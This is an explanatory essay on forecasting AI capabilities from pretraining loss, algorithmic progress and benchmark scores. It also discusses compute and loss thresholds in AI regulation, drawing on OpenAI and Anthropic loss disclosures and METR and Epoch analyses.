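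Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The team therefore combined 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores from 179 models, using the formula

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))**

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when c equals d. Many models took overlapping sets of tests, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. On this scale, algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

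The two estimates measure different things. Test scores reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can raise a score without changing the loss, and some developers may have tuned their models for popular benchmarks. The difference matters to a forecaster because, over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixfold gain to 216-fold.

A direct experiment gave a lower figure than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. Leading companies may have improved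 faster with methods they kept secret, and the experiment covers only pretraining. It also used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, and some methods help much more at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 on small models, added estimates for the rest, and could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Extrapolating to the scale of the largest models raised the gain to about 7,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage grew with scale.

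Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses hypothetical numbers to show how an algorithm's advantage can grow with compute. Suppose a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense network at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Its advantage then grows as C^0.11, where C is training compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, the advantage rises 20 percent a year without any new algorithms. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore expect some of the measured algorithmic progress to slow with it. Davidson thinks this effect distorts companies' internal figures only slightly, because they probably measure their progress every few months.

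### How much of the progress comes from better methods?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. This is plausible for Anthropic, but whether it holds for a given company depends on how fast that company's training runs have grown. The table uses GPT-4 as a common starting point, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, and divides the growth in effective compute over the next three and a half years between training compute and algorithmic progress. It uses logarithms because the factors multiply.

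| Model in late 2026 | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Share from methods, at 3× a year | Share from methods, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 47× | 50% | 62% |
| A Claude model at 10^26 FLOP | 5× | 71% | 80% |

The second row uses the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, so the share would be higher for a model that used less. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress, a range that overlaps with both rows.

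Compute still matters even if better methods account for most of the gains, because researchers need compute to find those methods. Under the formula Tadepalli assumed for research at Anthropic, halving research compute would slow software progress by 27 percent. Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report on his post.

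If Kaplan is right, a lab's total computing capacity is a better guide to its future models than its largest training run. Forecasters can also estimate total capacity from chip sales, leases and construction, while companies keep the size of individual runs secret. But total capacity includes chips used to serve customers, and nobody has published a law relating a lab's research compute to improvements in its methods.

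### OpenAI's loss series

A forecaster could avoid some of this uncertainty by looking at the loss itself. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

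*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code, and fits their losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The size of the change depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

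Kaplan's 2020 exponent for compute gives a rough idea of what these rates mean. From a loss of about 0.9, a fall of 0.022 is 2.4 percent and takes 1.6 times as much effective compute. A fall of 0.156 is 17 percent and takes about 45 times as much. On the usual trends, training compute grows about fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. OpenAI's loss fell much more slowly before 2026 than it would have with 15-fold annual growth, and faster afterwards.

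The recent fall looks less extraordinary over a longer period. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. With the same exponent, that difference corresponds to 31 times as much effective compute in two and a half years, or growth of about 4 times a year. The conversion is crude because Kaplan's team measured loss on web pages, not code, and their formula has no term for irreducible loss. Still, it suggests that the years before 2026 need at least as much explanation as the sudden improvement.

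### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then started to improve again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage and the shift to reasoning models.

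gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds some background. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all of that research and also use chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. It fits the timing well, but much of it relies on informal reports and guesses about which models share the same pretraining.

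A more consequential possibility is that AI tools have sped up the search for better methods. They probably have, but the available estimates are too small to explain a sevenfold change. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the speed-up at about 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress, because engineering is only part of research and experiments still need compute. Models have improved quickly in 2026, so the effect could be larger by now.

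Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for a change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token in the new vocabulary held 5 percent more text, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 for an equally good model, enough to hide two years of improvement at the early rate. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the later acceleration smaller. But GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had nearly the same loss, so a change of vocabulary before GPT-4o can't explain the whole flat period.

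OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing data it already has. Training compute for each base model would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. Loss on a second collection of text, measured per byte instead of per token, would test whether the fall is a measurement artifact. If OpenAI also disclosed when it developed the main improvements, outsiders could tell whether they were a backlog of old ideas or a burst of new ones. Without those disclosures, forecasters will have to wait to see whether the loss keeps falling. A one-time catch-up should fade within a year or so, while faster research should continue to lower the loss.

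### Anthropic's loss series

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing loss figures for Anthropic's models. These are some of the figures 机器之心 took from his charts. They include scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated form of Ho and colleagues' scale.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
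| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

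The two companies used different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster, but finds the change less distinct than OpenAI's. It suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

How much the fall in Anthropic's loss accelerated depends partly on whether the unreleased model is included. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by at most about 0.03 a year. Ending with the unreleased model instead raises the recent rate to 0.043. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit, so the fair comparison uses only released models. The figures above also have a gap between February 2025 and April 2026, so they don't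 show when most of the fall in that period happened.

Anthropic's data therefore provide little support for an industry-wide acceleration as sharp as OpenAI's. If AI tools had transformed pretraining research everywhere in early 2026, both companies' curves should have steepened sharply. Anthropic's steadier curve fits better with OpenAI having fallen behind its own trend and then caught up.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

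Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much about a model's ability unpredicted. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026) reports the same figures from his post. The last column shows separate estimates that Ho and colleagues made a year earlier, with o1 and o3 at their high reasoning settings.

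| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Scale of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. o3 scored higher than both because OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach it, like o1, to reason at length before answering. The pattern is milder among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

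Anthropic had an interest in the result because Kaplan was arguing against a limit based on loss, but the older scale supports him. It places GPT-4.5 about 43 percent of the way from GPT-4o to o3, compared with 45 percent on Anthropic's index. For o1, the figures are 69 and 70 percent. The scales probably share many benchmarks, so their agreement is more a check on Anthropic's calculation than independent evidence about the models.

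Loss still helps predict ability. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher without being trained to reason at length. Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A forecaster who predicts a certain loss can therefore expect at least the abilities that usually come with it, but has to guess separately how much reinforcement learning and reasoning will add.

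Faster growth in measured capabilities has not coincided with rapid falls in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of the best score on its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long they take people, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat in both months. According to Techkoll, OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's began to grow faster at the same time.

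Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three. Epoch links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, but several changes happened within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. The study found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. If so, a forecast based on a general index could be wrong for tasks that developers don't train for.

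In a research note on December 5, 2026, three METR researchers offered an explanation for the missing acceleration in 2026. They think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures only the first skill, while models can write as much as they need on the tests behind the capability indexes. Progress in using tokens could have raised scores while OpenAI's loss was flat. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. The hypothesis fits the pattern in OpenAI's models, but it explains the steady rise of the indexes in 2026 only if gains from using tokens slowed just as pretraining improved. That could have happened, because part of the rapid growth in reinforcement learning was a one-time catch-up.

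### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A forecaster often wants to know about one ability, but an index averages over many. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, and then improved sharply.

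Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
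|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each token can improve gradually while its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, and the sudden jumps mostly became smooth curves. It also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

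This helps with forecasting only up to a point. A user of a calculator or a computer program needs the whole answer to be right, so the jump in the right column is real for that user. Small errors in predicting p also lead to larger errors in predicting the share of correct answers. A forecaster who can predict only that p will be between 90 and 95 percent has to allow for anything from 35 to 60 percent correct answers.

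The scoring rule does not explain every jump, either. Du (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss and found that, on certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with measures that give partial credit. Models of different sizes performed alike if they had the same loss, which suggests that loss determines ability when nothing else changes. But the models all used the same text, vocabulary and network design, and the comparison covered only pretraining. Reinforcement learning breaks the relationship between loss and ability, as it did with o3.

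The thresholds are also hard to predict. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Researchers can find a threshold after some models have crossed it, but that is too late to forecast the first crossing.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Later forecasts of test results mostly add a step between loss and score. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta first predicted the probability the model would give to the right answers. Most of the difficulty is in converting that probability into a score, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 20 percent and each wrong answer at most 10 percent, it chooses correctly. If it instead gives the right answer 30 percent and one wrong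 answer 35 percent, it chooses incorrectly, even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

Gadre's forecasts were much better for the average than for single tasks, partly because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Ho and colleagues saw something similar across companies when they reduced each model's capability to one number. Their formula explained on average 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. These are fits to scores they already had, so true forecasts would be less accurate. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than its overall capability implied on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several Claude models doing worse on a test involving images.

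The formula also shows how steady progress can produce sudden change on a single test. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model one year before the midpoint would score 6 percent, and one a year after it would score 94 percent. Two years before the midpoint, the score would be 0.4 percent, leaving a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high for this reason.

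Converting capability into task length makes the forecast more concrete. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon had an R² of 0.85. It implies that capability growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the length of tasks models can complete by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of about four months. This forecast is useful for planning, but it extends the trend in capability without using compute, so it would not reflect a slowdown in chip supply or a new training method until capability scores changed.

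### Thresholds in law

Legislators also infer ability from compute when they decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their main compute threshold at 10^26. Compute is more practical than test scores because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

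| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Unknown | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About 9.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The higher threshold includes the largest known runs but excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier. Those models fall in the same category as Llama 3.1 405B, which is two years older. The figures for Llama and Kimi K2 cover only pretraining, but neither model is close enough to the next threshold for a modest amount of later training to push it over.

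According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. This would cover any Anthropic model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Some of its models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, however, and any that used less than 10^25 would still fall below the threshold, as would sparse and efficient models such as Kimi K2. At the speed Meta achieved and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $139 million for 10^26. The lower threshold would therefore cover many more companies if the rule were not restricted to large developers.

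Algorithmic progress would also undo the change quickly. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold a year. Legislators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three to six every year to keep covering the same level of ability, or raise it four- or fivefold a year to cover only the largest runs.

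A limit on loss would avoid part of this problem because it would account for better methods and data. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect progress made after pretraining. A simple loss limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

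Developers could also make the loss look worse without losing much. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, which need not harm the finished product. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a loss limit helpful but weaker than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. Making a model look worse on a test of the finished product is harder, because a company that makes its product perform badly loses customers.

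Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. This approach would measure ability more directly than any compute threshold, but only after training. Compute would still help decide in advance which training runs the evaluators should watch.
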